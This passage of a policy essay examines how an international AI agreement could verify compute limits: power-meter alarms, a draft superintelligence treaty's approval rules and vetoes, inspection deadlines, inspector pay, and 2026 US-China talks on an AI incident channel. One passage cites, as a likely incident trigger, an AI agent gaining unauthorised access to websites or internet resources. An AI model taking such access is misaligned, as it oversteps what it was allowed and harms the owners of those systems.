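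An automatic rule would remove the need for an accuser, but a government could still refuse to admit the inspectors. Political pressure might also shift to the negotiations over the limit, where powerful states could insist on one too high to ever apply to them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting these limits to later work. Because most alarms may be false when violations are rare, it would probably be better for an anomaly to trigger automatic access to the records, and a visit only if the discrepancy remained.

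The historical evidence for continuous monitoring is also weaker than the percentages make it seem. The percentages describe what negotiators wrote into treaties and don't show which methods caught violators. The 4.9% of two-country mechanisms with an organisation's inspectors appears to be only two or three cases. The test-ban network, one of the main models for the proposal, can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but chips produce no comparable signal. A network for monitoring chips would need meters close to them or data from the country under suspicion.

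### The case for less intrusive checks

One argument for relying on reports and occasional visits is that they require fewer inspectors than a permanent presence at each site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the United States stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Doing the same at 1,000 data centres would take 2,000 people. If three inspectors instead visited each site four times a year for two days, the visits would take 24,000 working days a year. At 300 working days per person per year, the figure the IAEA uses in its calculations, that is 80 people, before counting travel and analysis.

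Governments may also accept checks at a site's boundary more readily than checks inside it. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. They could weigh and scan vehicles but not enter the factory, so they learned little about the work inside.

Watching the factory gate suited a rule about missiles because a missile has to leave the factory to be useful. But an owner can misuse chips without moving them, so inspectors at a data centre would also need the network records or power readings discussed earlier.

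Another option is to limit the rules to what inspectors can check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An early AI agreement could similarly cover only large clusters. This would make false accusations less likely, but it would also permit activity that some members consider dangerous. The agreement's value would depend on how much of the danger comes from large clusters.

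### How the draft superintelligence treaty divides the work

The draft treaty, by contrast, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the treaty. Before starting any other run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit all the code and data and an estimate of the compute, and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could stay unregistered, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days at 40% of peak speed.

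Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would give an international technical body a list of the chips and their connections, updated at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until officials supervised their destruction.

The planned moves and training runs are triggers like those in nuclear safeguards and AI laws, except that the notice comes before the event and inspectors can say no. Credible information about a hidden site is another trigger. But the treaty relies on constant surveillance to check what chips at declared sites are doing, and on tracking new chips from the factory. Its drafters chose this because they expect that owners could defeat the security of current chips. They think it could take two to five more years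 to develop chips that inspectors can safely monitor from a distance.

The procedure for suspected hidden sites has a serious weakness, because the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but requires its own Executive Council to approve each one unanimously, and at first the two countries would be the council's only members. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, a rule that would make it much harder for either country to block one.

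The same two countries must also both approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP before a developer can start it. If they disagree about a run, the chips stay idle, whereas a disagreement over a challenge inspection keeps inspectors out of the suspected building. A future agreement could remove this difference by letting each of the two countries make a set number of visits a year without approval, as in New START. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, close to New START's 18.

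Without a veto, the process would be fast by diplomatic standards. An accused government would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Once the council approved an inspection, the government would have 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Even so, six days would pass if the accuser waited for the full answer before requesting an inspection, and the council has no deadline for its decision. In six days, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the treaty's limit. The accuser could save time by requesting an inspection immediately.

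The draft also relies on each country's satellites and intelligence services to find hidden sites. It would forbid members to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately conceal sites from it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two countries, so they consider such clauses new for an agreement with many members. The drafters point to similar language in the test-ban treaty, which seems to be missing from the database or classified differently there.

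### From an alarm to a response

In an earlier example, a data centre's power readings suggested undeclared work equivalent to that of 3,000 H100s. If all of that computing power went to one forbidden job, the job would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 9.6 days. Inspectors who noticed the discrepancy after the first week would have less than three days to stop it.

They would first preserve the evidence by telling the operator to keep all logs and drives and leave the chips in place, and by securing their own copy of the meter readings. The OPCW similarly advised Syria's new authorities to keep undeclared items where they were after experts from the former Assad government disclosed them in August 2025, because some might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). Poor security then delayed the OPCW's visit, and it did not receive the information it needed to travel safely until January 2026.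 Stored items can often be inspected after such a delay, but the contents of a chip's memory could be lost because the next job overwrites them.

The inspectors would then ask for an explanation specific enough to test. The operator could, for example, name a job it had forgotten to register, the chips that ran it and the hours it ran. "Inefficient software" would be too vague. A deadline is essential because questions can go unanswered for years. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN, Western Countries*, the UN's disarmament chief complained that Syria had failed since 2019 to resolve 20 questions about its chemical weapons, and that the OPCW could not arrange another round of talks.

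The draft treaty allows five days for an answer, which would be too long in the data-centre example. The operator could pause work equivalent to 3,000 chips while it prepared a reply, losing 360,000 chip-hours over five days. The pause would stop a forbidden job in time, but it would also punish an honest operator for a faulty meter, so an agreement might reserve pauses for large discrepancies.

Meanwhile, inspectors could check the finding by installing a second meter or rerunning some declared jobs to measure how much power they need. If the second meter showed almost no unexplained work, the first one was probably wrong and a visit might be unnecessary. If both meters agreed, the inspectors would open the network records for the hours with the largest difference.

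If the records did not settle the question, the inspectors would visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to protect secrets through "managed access", for example by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. In a data centre, the evidence is on the computers, so an AI agreement would need different rules. The inspectors might choose racks at random and have the chips in them sign a challenge. The isolated computers in Cankaya's design might then check the job records and release only a pass or fail result.

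The inspectors would still have to decide whether a violation was deliberate. One missing entry in the register could be a mistake, particularly if the operator's other records matched. False entries that hid the same job in two separate records would be much stronger evidence of intent. The operator might also have deceived its own government, which matters if the response is aimed at the whole country. Such conclusions can take years. The OPCW's finding on the 2017 sarin attacks came three years later.

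The draft treaty shortens this step. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the other members may assume that it is trying to create superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. That would allow a faster response, but members could also mistake a 20% accounting error for a threat to everyone, and a developer's estimate could easily be that far off.

A mistake at this stage could do serious harm because of the responses available. The council could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. They would have to explain their purpose publicly and stop once the danger was over, but the council would review an attack only after it had begun. The drafters argue that governments would take such action in an emergency anyway, and that written limits might prevent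 abuse. Requiring the evidence to be re-tested before any attack, unless delay would clearly be too dangerous, would reduce the risk of bombing a data centre because of a broken meter.

### Refusal, secrecy and skilled inspectors

An agreement can discourage operators from refusing inspections by setting the consequence in advance. The draft treaty requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify, so an operator that locks inspectors out of a declared site loses the use of its chips, even if nobody proves a violation. This does not work for an undeclared building, because inspectors cannot confirm that the equipment inside is off. They would have to rely on outside pressure, as the IAEA did in North Korea.

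The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites to protect secrets, although it says other members might find such exceptions unfair. Under the draft, inspectors on a challenge inspection must pass on only relevant information, but the technical body must share everything it receives with the United States and China. A European company could reasonably fear that both governments would see its secrets. Giving the technical body only hashes and brief results, as in Cankaya's design, would reduce that risk.

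Inspectors also need enough skill to judge the explanations they receive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits employment to seven years. AI methods change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors recruited from the industry would need regular training.

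Competitive salaries would cost little compared with the chips. At $500,000 each, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's worldwide estimate would cost $116 million a year, less than a third of the price of 10,000 chips at $40,000 each. Many of the inspectors could be technicians, since counting chips and checking seals does not require the ability to train a leading model. Conflicts of interest may be a harder problem, because an inspector might hope for a job at the company under inspection.

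### What the White House accord and the US-China dialogue provide

Neither of the main political initiatives of autumn 2026 creates an inspection system. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could provide a useful second source of information on a company's chips and training runs, but the accord doesn't give government inspectors the right to enter data centres.

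The agreement with China concerns warnings about incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials on 20 September and left chip export controls out of it. Less than a week later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Neither statement mentions chip declarations or a right to verify a report.

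The channel would be an event-triggered reporting system with no inventory or inspectorate, and its trigger is still undefined. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

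Triolo added that each country would first need a domestic system that made its companies report serious incidents. As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors would find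 human involvement harder to verify than a limit on training, because the same chips and software can support a military decision with or without human approval.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation of AI and anything that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. An international body that could order inspections of American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position.
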